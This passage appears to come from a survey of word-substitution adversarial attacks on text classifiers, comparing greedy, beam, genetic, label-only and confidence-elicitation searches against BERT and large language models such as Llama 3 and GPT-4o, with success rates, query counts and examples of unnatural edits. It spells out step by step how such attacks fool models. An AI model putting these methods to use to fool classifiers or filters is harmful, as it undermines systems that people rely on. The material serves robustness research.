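| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% | 47.3% | 96.6% |

With the counter-fitted vectors, switching from full greedy search to particle swarm search raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points but took 25 times as many queries. Switching from the vectors to HowNet while keeping full greedy search raised it by 54 points. With HowNet, even the search that used the fewest queries in the table (364 per success) succeeded on 91.9% of the reviews, nearly twice the rate of the search that used the most queries with the vectors.

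A published success rate therefore reflects the replacements and filters more than the search. For this reason, *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, a page in the TextAttack software's documentation, advises against directly comparing its ready-made attacks.

In all 15 experiments that Yoo and colleagues report, a beam of eight had a higher success rate than full greedy search, by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points. Particle swarm search did slightly better than the beam, by 1.2% on average, but needed about six times as many queries. Genetic search beat the beam of eight in only one experiment and used more queries in 11.

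Wide searches are most practical on short texts. On SNLI with the counter-fitted vectors, even a beam of eight needed 18 queries per success, fewer than ranking by deletion, and it succeeded slightly more often. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything longer than a few sentences, unless the attacker doesn't care how many queries the search takes.

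#### Fewer edits

The table also shows that a beam improves the text very little. As with HowNet, full greedy search changed about half as many words as ranking by deletion. A beam of eight lowered the share of words changed by only another 0.2 percentage points, or about one edit for every three Yelp reviews of average length. On the shorter texts, with HowNet replacements, the beam lowered the share only from 6.14% to 6.10% on MR and left it at 5.02% on SNLI. Most of the benefit therefore comes from considering every word at each step rather than from keeping more texts.

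These figures may understate what beam search can do, because they exclude every text on which at least one search failed. Those texts are harder, and attacking them is more likely to require several edits that work well together.

In the benchmark, genetic search and particle swarm search both changed more words than full greedy search in all 15 experiments, although Alzantot and colleagues had expected a population of texts to lead to attacks with fewer edits. This is probably because both searches rely partly on random edits and stop at the first success, without removing unnecessary edits.

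Yoo and colleagues suggest that greedy search is hard to beat because the problem may be approximately submodular for models like BERT. This means that an edit adds less when the text already contains other edits. Greedy search tends to do well on such problems because an edit that looks weak at the start won't become strong later. The example with A, B and C breaks this rule, since edit C lowers the probability by only 0.05 on its own but by 0.35 after B. If such combinations are rare in real texts, a beam will seldom find anything that greedy search misses.

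#### Two more comparisons

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's ranked greedy search with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, using both with the same filters to attack BERT on 1,000 film reviews from MR. With TextFooler's filters, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews and the genetic search on 95.0%. With much stricter filters, the rates fell to 10.6% and 12.0%.

The genetic search was therefore the better of the two, and Morris and colleagues attribute the lead that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler to its looser filters. With the loose filters, the genetic search needed 3,226 queries per review instead of 77, but changed 17.2% of the words instead of 18.9%. With the strict filters, it needed 4,432 queries instead of 27, but changed 11.0% of the words instead of 11.1%. Under the strict filters, people rated the texts from both searches about equally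 for keeping their meaning.

Berger and colleagues questioned whether attackers need a search at all. Besides their random attack, they tested attacks that go through the words once, replace each with a candidate chosen by a fixed rule, and keep the change if it helps. One rule picks the allowed word whose vector is farthest from the original word's.

On MR with strict filters, this rule succeeded on 12.3% of the reviews with about five queries each. A beam of eight succeeded on 21.8% with 175 queries, and particle swarm search on 22.0% with 2,456. Without filters, the rule succeeded on 78.3% with about 11 queries. Always choosing the nearest word succeeded on only 55.5%, which suggests that much of the attack's success comes from moving away from the original meaning.

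These results support the conclusion of Berger and colleagues that simple rules are enough if the attacker cares only about success. An attacker who also wants few edits does better with full greedy or beam search. Without filters, the farthest-word rule changed 27.1% of the words, full greedy search 9.2% and beam search 8.9%. In a 20-word review, that is five or six changed words with the farthest-word rule and about two with either search. Full greedy search again accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and doubling the beam width from four to eight did not reduce the share of changed words any further.

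### Guiding the beam with all the labels

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, combined beam search with a different way of scoring texts. Most attacks look only at the probability of the correct label. With three or more labels, this can be misleading, because the victim changes its answer only when some other label overtakes the correct one. Liu and colleagues therefore use the gap

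F_y(x') − max F_z(x'), taken over all labels z other than y,

where y is the correct label. The attack succeeds when the gap becomes negative.

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.48 on one edited text and the two other labels 0.26 each. On a second text, it gives the correct label 0.50 and the others 0.41 and 0.09. An attack that uses only the correct label's probability picks the first text. The second is closer to success, because the correct label leads the next most likely label by 0.09 rather than 0.22. With only two labels, this gap is 2F_y − 1, so ranking texts by the gap gives the same order as ranking them by the correct label's probability.

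Liu and colleagues take their edits from CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, which can replace, insert and merge words. CLARE searches greedily, but their attack keeps ten texts, finds the ten best edits for each, and keeps the best ten of the resulting 100 texts. It repeats this for up to ten rounds.

Against BERT on Yelp, this raised the success rate from CLARE's 79.7% to 99.2% and cut the share of words changed from 10.3% to 4.9%. On AG News, the success rate rose from 79.1% to 87.7%, but the share of words changed stayed about the same (6.1% and 6.0%).

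Part of this gain comes from the scoring. When both attacks could run for 20 rounds on AG News, beam search with the ordinary score reached 88.1%, nine points above CLARE, and using the gap added another five. The longer search also changed 9.2% of the words, compared with CLARE's 6.1%.

Liu and colleagues tested beam widths from one to ten. On AG News, the widest beam succeeded on 17.6 percentage points more texts than greedy search, a much bigger gain than Yoo and colleagues found in their benchmark. The limit of ten rounds may explain some of this, because a greedy search that wastes its early edits has too few rounds left to make up for them. Beam width barely affected the quality of the texts. On Yelp, the share of words changed stayed between about 5.0% and 5.4% at all widths, and perplexity and grammatical errors were just as stable.

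Several of their examples need only one edit and still read oddly. The attack inserted a word into a hotel review to produce "This hotel is really being nice", and it changed "Their food" to "Their food styling" in a restaurant review. Both examples would score well on a metric that only counts edits.

### BeamAttack

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) reduces the number of texts beam search has to try by first ranking the words by importance. The attack takes the most important word, tries its candidates in every text in the beam, keeps the best ten texts, and moves on to the next word. Each step tries replacements for only one word, so the number of texts tried grows with b × W × T instead of b × W² × T.

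This shortcut could force the attack to edit every word it comes to, even those better left alone. BeamAttack avoids this by considering the texts from the previous step alongside the new ones, so a text can pass through a step unchanged. If several texts fool the victim at the same step, the attack returns the one most similar to the original according to an automatic score.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose the words are ranked in that order. After considering A and B, a beam of two holds the text with A and B (0.62) and the text with A alone (0.70). It has dropped the text with B alone (0.75), so the attack makes all three edits. A beam of three keeps the text with B alone and finds B and C at the next step, so the search that takes less computation needs a wider beam to find the same answer.

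BeamAttack also takes replacements from two sources, with up to 50 candidates per word from word vectors and another 50 from BERT's predictions. Against a BERT classifier on MR, it succeeded on 97.9% of the reviews and changed 9.7% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 90.5% and changed 20.9%. It used 650 queries per review, compared with 114 for TextFooler and 5,125 for particle swarm search. On SNLI, it changed 13.8% of the words, twice as many as BAE.

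The attacks in this comparison also differ in their replacements and filters. Zhu and colleagues then tested the two main changes separately on MR, and these further tests appear to start from the same basic attack.

| Version of the attack | Success | Words changed | Similarity to original | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 | 89.0% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 101 |
| Beam of 5 | 91.6% | 15.1% | 82.8% | 313 |
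| Beam of 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 83.1% | 516 |
| Replacements from vectors only | 89.0% | 15.3% | 81.2% | 101 |
| Replacements from BERT only | 93.6% | 13.1% | 82.6% | 101 |
| Both sources | 95.3% | 11.7% | 84.9% | 140 |

Using both sources of replacement words improved the attack more than widening the beam did, although the attack is named mainly for the beam. A beam ten times as wide used five times as many queries and reduced the share of words changed by less than half a percentage point. Using both sources reduced that share by 3.6 points with about 40 extra queries, and also increased the success rate more.

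One example is a review that praises a play for creating "an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters". BeamAttack changed only "empathy" to "pity", while TextFooler produced "an enormous foreboding of empathy for its specs" and also replaced a verb with "leeds". BeamAttack's version is far more readable, though "pity" slightly changes the meaning of the praise.

### BeamAttack with deletions and LIME

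*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* extends the method by letting the attack delete a word at each step, as well as replace it or leave it alone. The attack usually collects ten successful texts before it stops, and returns the one whose meaning is closest to the original according to BLEURT, an automatic similarity measure. It can also rank the words with LIME instead of masking them one at a time.

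The 2025 study attacked three classifiers on five tasks related to misinformation, such as fact-checking and detecting rumours on Twitter. The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the rate across all the experiments was 97.2%, and it fell to 80% against BERT on rumour detection. The hardest model to fool was a version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, trained partly on adversarial examples.

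On short propaganda texts, BERT-Attack succeeded against this model 32% of the time, while the extended BeamAttack succeeded 97% of the time. The average similarity score fell from 0.69 to 0.55, and the number of queries rose from 118 to 10,287. Some of the added successes probably came from texts on which the attack could succeed only by making large changes.

For BERT on fact-checking, LIME raised the similarity score from 0.82 to 0.84 but took 5,520 queries instead of 733. On rumours, it took nearly three times as many queries as ordinary ranking and reduced the success rate from 90% to 70%.

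In this study, a wider search brought the edited texts closer to the originals, though slowly. On 30 propaganda texts, the researchers increased both the beam width and the number of candidates per word from 10 to 100. The success rate rose from 93% to 100%, reaching 100% at a width of 20. The similarity score rose from 0.58 to 0.63, while the number of queries per text rose from 531 to 16,500.

Automatic scores like these gave little indication of how people would judge the texts. Judges in a 2024 competition examined a sample of the attack's texts and found that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The sample was not typical, since all of it came from the fact-checking task and 96% targeted the hardened RoBERTa model.

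The researchers attribute many of the nonsensical texts to the deletions and many of the changes in meaning to the masked language model. That model suggests words that fit the gap, but its input doesn't include the original word. The beam search then favours the suggestions that move the victim model's score most. In one case, a single edit changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", which is still grammatical.

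More than a third of the successful attacks in this study changed only one word. A better search could not have reduced the number of edits in those texts, and only a better choice of word could have made them more readable.

### Running several searches in turn

An attacker with queries to spare can also run different attacks one after another. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, argue that this works because a weaker attack may succeed on texts where stronger ones fail. Their method chooses three of seven attacks and the order to run them in, which allows 210 sequences. It looks for a sequence that succeeds often and changes few words, testing each one it considers on 100 film reviews.

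When the chosen sequence runs on a new text, each attack starts from the original and uses whatever queries remain. If its result changes too many words or differs too much in meaning, the next attack runs. Chen and colleagues report that the sequence consistently beat the individual attacks. All seven attacks in the pool use only the label the victim model outputs, and one of them, LimeAttack, itself uses beam search.

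## Attacks that see only labels, and attacks on large language models

Most of the searches described rely on the victim model's probabilities, but many systems don't reveal any. A social media site that filters toxic comments may show only whether it has accepted a comment, and a chatbot that sorts reviews returns just a word or a sentence. Attackers then usually change many words to get a wrong answer and undo as many of the changes as they can. If they run out of queries early, most of the changes stay in the text. With a large language model, the attacker can also ask the model how confident it is.

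### Why greedy search stalls

A greedy search relies on drops in the score, but an attacker who sees only labels can't detect a drop unless the label changes. In the worked example above, this attacker would get "negative" for the original film review and for all 12 deletions, so every word would rank equally. The three replacements for "contrived" would also get "negative", so the attacker couldn't tell that "engineered" was the best.

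*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) gets around this by querying smaller pieces of the text. When a replacement doesn't flip the label of the whole review, the attack still keeps it if it flips the label of its own sentence, or of a group of sentences that includes that sentence. Once the review's label flips, the attack restores every word it didn't need to change. On IMDB, the attack lowered the accuracy of all three classifiers by more than 50 percentage points while changing about 3% of the words. But the number of sentence groups can double with each extra sentence, and the method helps little with the single-sentence reviews in MR.

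### Getting the wrong answer first

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, take a different approach, and many later label-only attacks start the same way. They look for the x' that maximises

S(x, x'), provided that F(x') ≠ F(x),

where S is the similarity between the two texts. They measure it with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector. The attacker can compute S without querying the victim, so the search again has a number to improve. The victim's label serves only as a yes-or-no check. The original text fails this check, so the search has to start from a text that already fools the victim.

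1. Pick words at random, up to 30% of the text, and replace each with a random synonym until the label flips. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest counter-fitted word vectors and must be the same part of speech.
2. Try putting each original word back on its own. Rank the restorations that leave the label wrong by how similar they make the text to the original, then make them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.
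3. Run a genetic search with a population of 30 for up to 100 rounds. It mixes texts, restores more original words and tries closer synonyms, keeping only texts that still fool the victim.

Maheshwary and colleagues measured how much each step helped against BERT.

| Steps completed | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | SNLI: words changed | SNLI: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
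| 1 and 2 | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

In an IMDB review of average length, the number of changed words falls from about 43 to 13 and then to 7. The full attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed half as many words. It did better with less information, probably because it can undo its edits, which TextFooler never does, and because it can use far more queries. A full run of the genetic search can take thousands of them.

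### When the queries run out

If a greedy attack with score access runs out of queries, it has usually failed, leaving a lightly edited text that the victim still classifies correctly. A label-only attack has already succeeded after its first step, but stopping there leaves a text full of random synonyms.

In the experiments in *LBA*, with a limit of 1,000 queries on IMDB, the method of Maheshwary and colleagues changed 18.8% of the words, or about 40 per review, instead of the 3.1% they had reported. On MR with a limit of 50 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of the reviews. TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7%, even though it uses the model's scores, because ranking the words of a 20-word review takes about 20 of the 50 queries. But the earlier label-only attacks changed between 22% and 31% of the words, while TextFooler changed 11%.

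With 100 queries, the label-only attack TextHoaxer changed "manages to escape the shackles of its own" to "manages to eloped the cuffed of its singly", leaving the next word, "clichés", unchanged.

### LBA: sampling edits on a small budget

The LBA attack aims for the best text it can find within a fixed number of queries, η. It maximises

Q(x', x), provided that F(x') ≠ F(x) and the attack uses at most η queries,

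where Q is a weighted sum of four automatic measures. Half the weight goes to changing few words, a quarter to sentence similarity, 15% to avoiding grammatical errors and 10% to low perplexity.

LBA starts with the same random replacements as the earlier attacks. Those attacks then typically settle one word position at a time and don't go back to it. LBA picks one of the changed positions at random, proposes another synonym, and scores the new text as

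π(x') = A(x') × Q(x', x).

A is higher for positions that the attack changed in many of the successful texts it has found so far, so it roughly ranks positions by importance using only labels. LBA then accepts or rejects the new text at random, with a better chance of acceptance the higher the text scores relative to the current one. It queries the victim only about the texts it accepts, so it can reject a poor proposal without using a query. If a query confirms that the label is still wrong, the attack also tries to restore more of the original words.

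The query limits range from 50 to 150 on MR and from 400 to 1,000 on IMDB. The table compares LBA with TextHoaxer, the best of the earlier label-only attacks at the lowest limits, using BERT as the victim. Both attacks have the same success rate because they share a starting procedure.

| Dataset | Query limit | Success | Words changed (TextHoaxer / LBA) | Similarity (TextHoaxer / LBA) | Perplexity (TextHoaxer / LBA) |
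|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 21.6% / 14.0% | 0.79 / 0.85 | 304 / 209 |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 25.4% / 14.3% | 0.79 / 0.85 | 475 / 293 |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 17.2% / 8.2% | 0.86 / 0.93 | 199 / 105 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 14.1% / 4.2% | 0.90 / 0.97 | 176 / 90 |

On short texts, most of this advantage disappears with more queries. At 150 queries on MR, LBA changed 12.1% of the words, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier attack, and both had an average similarity of 0.87.

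These measures also favour LBA because it optimises all four of them directly. The differences were smaller when ten volunteers labelled a sample of the edited texts. They gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's MR reviews, compared with 62.8% to 67.5% for the other attacks. On IMDB, the figures were 90.6% for LBA and 88.6% for the next best. LBA therefore seems to be a real but modest improvement, though the volunteers still disagreed with the original label on about three in ten of its short MR reviews.

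### Limiting the edits from the start

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, argue that starting from a heavily edited text wastes queries and harms quality. Their attack starts from the original and gets a score from labels by averaging many of them. It keeps a small set of words S in place, masks other words at random, and counts how often the label stays the same:

p_S = the probability that F(z) = F(x), where z is a randomly masked version of x that keeps every word in S.

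If p_S is high, the words in S are enough to preserve the label, so the attack replaces those words. In the MR phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great". The label still changes too often when only that word is kept, so the attack adds "character", and the pair passes the threshold. The attack builds S greedily rather than with beam search because estimating p_S takes many queries.

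PivotAttack also skips any text with too many changed words. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, it succeeded on 47.5% of the reviews and changed 5.9% of the words. With the same number of queries, LBA succeeded on 93.6% of the reviews and changed 12.4% of the words. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many label-only successes depend on changing a lot of words.

In the OASIS experiments, Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries but accepted only texts with at most 10% of the words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, their sequence of attacks succeeded on 36.8% of AG News articles and 75.1% of Yelp reviews. These limits don't guarantee good English. One accepted text contains the phrase "coldly are now two signs that".

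### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text either from a prompt that lists the possible labels or after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Liang and colleagues tried both with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and used only prompts with Google's Gemma 3. The table gives PivotAttack's success rates with 100 queries. The Amazon dataset contains product reviews, and the Yahoo dataset contains questions and answers on ten topics.

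| Victim | MR | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 30.6% | 9.7% | 15.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 32.1% | 29.6% | 3.9% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt only | 44.1% | 52.6% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3, prompt only | 62.2% | 54.6% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 88.7% |

The models that relied on a prompt were easier to fool than BERT on most datasets, and fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on all five. But fine-tuning has not helped in every study. In OASIS, Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries, and their attack succeeded on 64.2% of Yelp reviews against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and on 40.1% against one that used only a prompt.

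The LBA experiments also included two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. With 200 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded on 63.1% of Yelp reviews against Llama 2 and 74.7% against Vicuna, compared with 97.1% against BERT. LBA also had to change more words, 12.9% for Llama 2 and 9.8% for Vicuna, compared with 8.2% for BERT. In a restaurant review that fooled Llama 2, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks".

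A third victim model, labelled GPT-4o, was even harder to attack. The attacks succeeded on 50.7% of the Yelp reviews, and LBA changed 22.3% of the words. It is unclear which model this was, because the version given is GPT-4o-mini-tts, the name of a small text-to-speech model.

### Asking the model how confident it is

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, recover a rough score by asking the victim for one. Their attack first asks for several guesses at the answer, 20 for sentiment and news topics and six for yes-or-no questions. A second prompt asks how confident the model is in each guess, on a scale from "Lowest" to "Highest", which the attack converts to 1 to 5 points. It adds up the points for each label, with small constant terms, and estimates the probability of label c as

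μ_c = α_c / Σ_j α_j,

where α_c is the total for that label. Suppose the model guesses "true" five times with "High" confidence and "false" once with "Low" confidence. Leaving out the constants, "true" gets 20 points and "false" gets 2, so the estimated probability of "true" is 20/22, or 91%.

This makes greedy search possible again. The basic attack selects up to five words at random, tries synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the estimated probability of the current answer. Every edited text must also have a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

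Against Llama 3 8B on SST-2, the attack succeeded on 19.7% of the sentences, twice the rate of SSPAttack, a label-only method that starts with heavy edits. It used 26 queries per success, compared with 83 for SSPAttack. Its edited texts had a perplexity of 111, compared with 144 for SSPAttack's, while the original texts had a perplexity of about 70 in both cases. Ranking the words by deletion, again using the stated confidence, raised the attack's success rate to 28.3%.

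The feedback matters a lot. Formento and colleagues also tested an attack that simply asks the model to reword the text with synonyms, up to 20 times, and checks whether any version fools it. Against Llama 3 8B, this attack succeeded on only 2.2% of the SST-2 sentences.

The attack did best on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, with a success rate of 45.7% against Llama 3 8B. But that model answered only about 60% of the original questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. Many of its correct answers may have been close to guesses, which would make them easier to reverse.

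Formento and colleagues also attacked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The attacks in the first two columns below tried up to 20 candidates per word. Those in the last column tried up to 50 and ranked words by deletion, with more edits on SST-2 and AG News.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.9% | 14.6% | 28.4% |
| AG News | 24.6% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
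| StrategyQA | 60.0% | 29.7% | 36.8% |

GPT-4o was roughly twice as hard to fool with 20 candidates, but it was far from immune. The stronger attack needed 412 queries per success on AG News. GPT-4o is the most capable model these studies attacked as a classifier. It is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the same attacks would fool them.

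Several of the successful edits are bad English. One changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women". On StrategyQA, "Would human race go extinct without chlorophyll?" became "Would humanistic race will extinct without chlorophyll?", and Llama 3 changed its answer from true to false. Another edit reads well but may change the meaning of the question. It replaced "related to" with "connected to" in a question about whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar. The answer depends on how many descendants each man has, and "connected to" need not mean "descended from".

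### RL-ATTACK: training an attacker on one victim

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose replacements that work against a particular victim. The paper uses the term "large language models" for BERT-based classifiers as well, and all the victims in its language inference experiments are BERT classifiers. The attack also needs access to the victim's scores.

The attacker is itself a BERT model that proposes words for masked positions. During training, it replaces words at random positions and receives a reward for each edited text:

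r = α × (drop in the probability of the correct label) + (1 − α) × (similarity to the original).

The training gradually makes high-reward replacements more likely. To attack a new text, RL-ATTACK ranks the words and punctuation marks by the effect of deleting each one, takes the top three, and tries up to 40 replacements for each, greedily keeping those that lower the score most.

On SNLI, this left BERT with an accuracy of 2.0% after an average of 13 queries per text. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, accuracy fell to 0.9% and 0.8% with about 15 queries. On SNLI, TextFooler left accuracy at 4.0% and used 60 queries.

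The query counts exclude the queries the attacker made to the victim during training. Training also made less difference than the headline results suggest. The same attack with an ordinary, untrained BERT reduced accuracy to 5.7% on SNLI and to 3.0% and 2.1% on MultiNLI.

Chen and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The average was between 0.65 and 0.73, higher than TextFooler's 0.45 to 0.58 on the same data. The limit of three edits is probably the reason, since the final version of the attack sets α to 1, which removes similarity from the reward.

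A similarity score also can't show whether the second sentence still follows from the first. The attacker may use any item in BERT's vocabulary, not just synonyms, so some edits may change the correct answer, and the victim model is then right to change its answer too. PivotAttack, which uses only close neighbours of the original words and sees only labels, succeeded on just 25.8% of SNLI texts with 100 queries. RL-ATTACK has no grammar filter either. In one example, it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", and the resulting "peopleg" changed BERT's answer.

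## The kinds of unnatural edit and the word lists behind them

An attack can only use words from its candidate lists, so a better search helps little if the lists contain few good replacements. Most words on these lists are not synonyms of the original word, and the typical fault depends on where the list comes from. Thesaurus lists mix synonyms for different senses of a word, while lists built from word vectors include loosely related words and wrong grammatical forms. Masked language models produce words that fit the sentence but change its meaning.

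### Six kinds of bad edit

| What went wrong | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | One man shows the ransom money to the other | One man testify the ransom money to the other |
| Wrong word class | A man with headphones is biking | A man with headphones is motorcycle |
| Wrong inflection | A grating, emaciated flick | A grates, lanky flick |
| Odd register | Great character interaction | Gargantuan character interaction |
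| Changed meaning | a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike |
| Broken phrase | high school | tall school |

TextFooler made the first five edits. Jin and colleagues published the first two in an analysis of their own attack's errors, and Morris and colleagues published the next three. The last edit comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021). *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* uses it to show what happens when an attack replaces one word of a set phrase.

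"Show" is close to "testify" when it means to give evidence, but not when it means showing somebody money. The edit also loses the "-s" that the verb needs, so it belongs in two rows of the table, as many bad edits do. "Motorcycle" is a reasonable neighbour of the noun "biking", but the sentence uses "biking" as a verb. "Grates" is a form of the right word, but not one that can follow "a" and describe a film.

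"Gargantuan character interaction" is grammatical and still sounds like praise, but hardly anyone would write it. "Baffling" is a more serious problem because it changes the reviewer's opinion. If the edited review calls the film baffling and sappy, a classifier may be right to label it negative.

"Tall" is a fair synonym for "high" on its own, but not in "high school". Yang and colleagues also give the examples of "Fresh York" for "New York" and "Device Learning" for "Machine Learning". Their own attack first checks whether WordNet has a synonym for a pair of neighbouring words, and replaces the pair as a unit if it does. This turns "high school" into "secondary school", which is a good replacement. It also produces "Empire State" and "Data Mining" for the other two phrases, which read better than the word-by-word versions but don't mean quite the same as the originals.

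Researchers chose these examples to illustrate faults, but Morris and colleagues also printed ten attacks on MR reviews picked at random. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them. One of the nine reads well, with "a passable date film" changed to "a presentable date film". Among the others, "some clever bits" became "some clever smithereens", "a story powerful enough" became "a story pompous enough", and "impossible" became "conceivable", which is nearly its opposite. In a negative review, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". In a review of the film *Possession*, the attack changed the title to "property", as if it were an ordinary noun.

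### Counting the grammatical errors

Morris and colleagues also ran the original and edited texts through LanguageTool, a free grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules. The checker found more errors in the edited version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the texts from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For TextFooler, the share ranged from 28.3% on the short MR reviews to 61.2% on Yelp, where it makes many more edits per review.

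The genetic attack and TextFooler use the same word vectors, but the genetic attack's language-model filter probably removes some of the errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the genetic attack targeted an LSTM and TextFooler targeted BERT.

The edits made some kinds of error far more common. The table shows how many of each kind LanguageTool found before and after editing in 3,115 texts from the two attacks combined.

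| Error | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "can't", "didn't" and so on | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares" |
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| "-ing" form without "am", "is" or "are" | 3 | 112 | "we wanting" |
| Wrong verb form after "they" and similar words | 7 | 78 | "they does" |
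| Noun straight after a pronoun | 6 | 73 | "it game" |
| Missing verb after "can" and similar words | 4 | 46 | "we can appreciative it" |

These seven errors rose about sixteenfold, from 67 to 1,054. In each case, English requires a particular form or class of word, and the attack has used another. Morris and colleagues note that many of these errors are ones people rarely make, so a single one can reveal that a text was edited. The true numbers are probably higher, because LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms.

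### WordNet and the senses of "recommend"

WordNet sorts English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms, each for one meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several sets. For the verb "recommend", the online dictionary HyperDic lists three:

- push for something: recommend, urge, advocate
- express a good opinion of: recommend, commend
- make attractive or acceptable: recommend (no synonyms)

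*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) applies this to a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". The reviewer is praising the film, so the only suitable replacement for "recommend" is "commend". "I highly commend it" is a little stiff, but it means the same thing.

PWWS pools the synonyms from every WordNet set that contains a word, without checking which meaning the sentence uses. Its candidates for "recommend" are therefore "commend", "urge" and "advocate". If "urge" lowers the victim model's score most, "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it".

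The more meanings a word has, the smaller the share of its pooled synonym list that fits a given sentence. If a word has s meanings with equally many synonyms each, only 1/s of the list fits, or 20% for a word with five meanings.

This also explains some of the strangest PWWS edits. In Ren and colleagues' example, "small love story" became "belittled passion taradiddle". A taradiddle is a petty lie, which is one meaning of "story". Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful PWWS attacks in an existing collection to avoid being accused of picking bad ones. In the first, "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". In the last, "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

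WordNet's other weakness is its short lists. In Zang and colleagues' experiments, it supplied only three or four candidates per word on average, and it has none for many words, including many names. Ren and colleagues therefore also let PWWS swap a name for another of the same type, such as one place for another. The attack picks the name that appears most often in texts with a different label.

They describe this as a slight change in meaning. That may be true of a film review that mentions a city, but changing the country in a news report changes the facts. The new name also comes from texts on other topics, so it may give even a careful reader some reason to choose a different label.

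Attacks on large language models still use WordNet. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks meant to lower the confidence a model states in its answers. They look up synonyms in WordNet and use GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, to measure how close each synonym is to the original word. Since GloVe has only one vector per word, this comparison doesn't account for which meaning the word has in the sentence.

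### HowNet

HowNet describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a meaning of one has the same sememes as a meaning of the other. This gave them between 11 and 14 candidates per word. They also required the same part of speech and put each replacement into the right grammatical form, which should prevent errors like "a grates".

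However, 2,000 units are too few to separate every pair of words with different meanings. Zang and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence about a woman who breaks a "pie dish". WordNet has no synonyms for "pie", while HowNet gives more than 60 candidates, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues consider many of the candidates appropriate.

These substitutions are appropriate in that they keep the sentence grammatical and don't change its sentiment. But popcorn and pie are different foods, so swapping one for the other in SNLI could easily change the correct answer.

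HowNet doesn't solve the problem of multiple meanings either. Yang and colleagues point out that "apple" has sememes for both a fruit and a computer. Because a substitute only has to match one meaning, the list for "apple" can contain words for either.

### Counter-fitted word vectors

Word vectors such as GloVe are based on the contexts in which words appear, so words that occur in similar sentences get similar vectors. Opposites often occur in similar sentences too. According to Yang and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly".

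*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced a way to correct this by using lists of known synonyms and antonyms to adjust existing vectors, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. The lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 common words from film subtitles.

This removes most opposites from the neighbour lists, but it can't fill the lists with synonyms. Each pair gives two words one synonym each, which comes to

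2 × 31,828 / 76,427 ≈ 0.83

known synonyms per word. TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours for each word, so nearly all of them must be there for some other reason, mainly because they appear in similar contexts.

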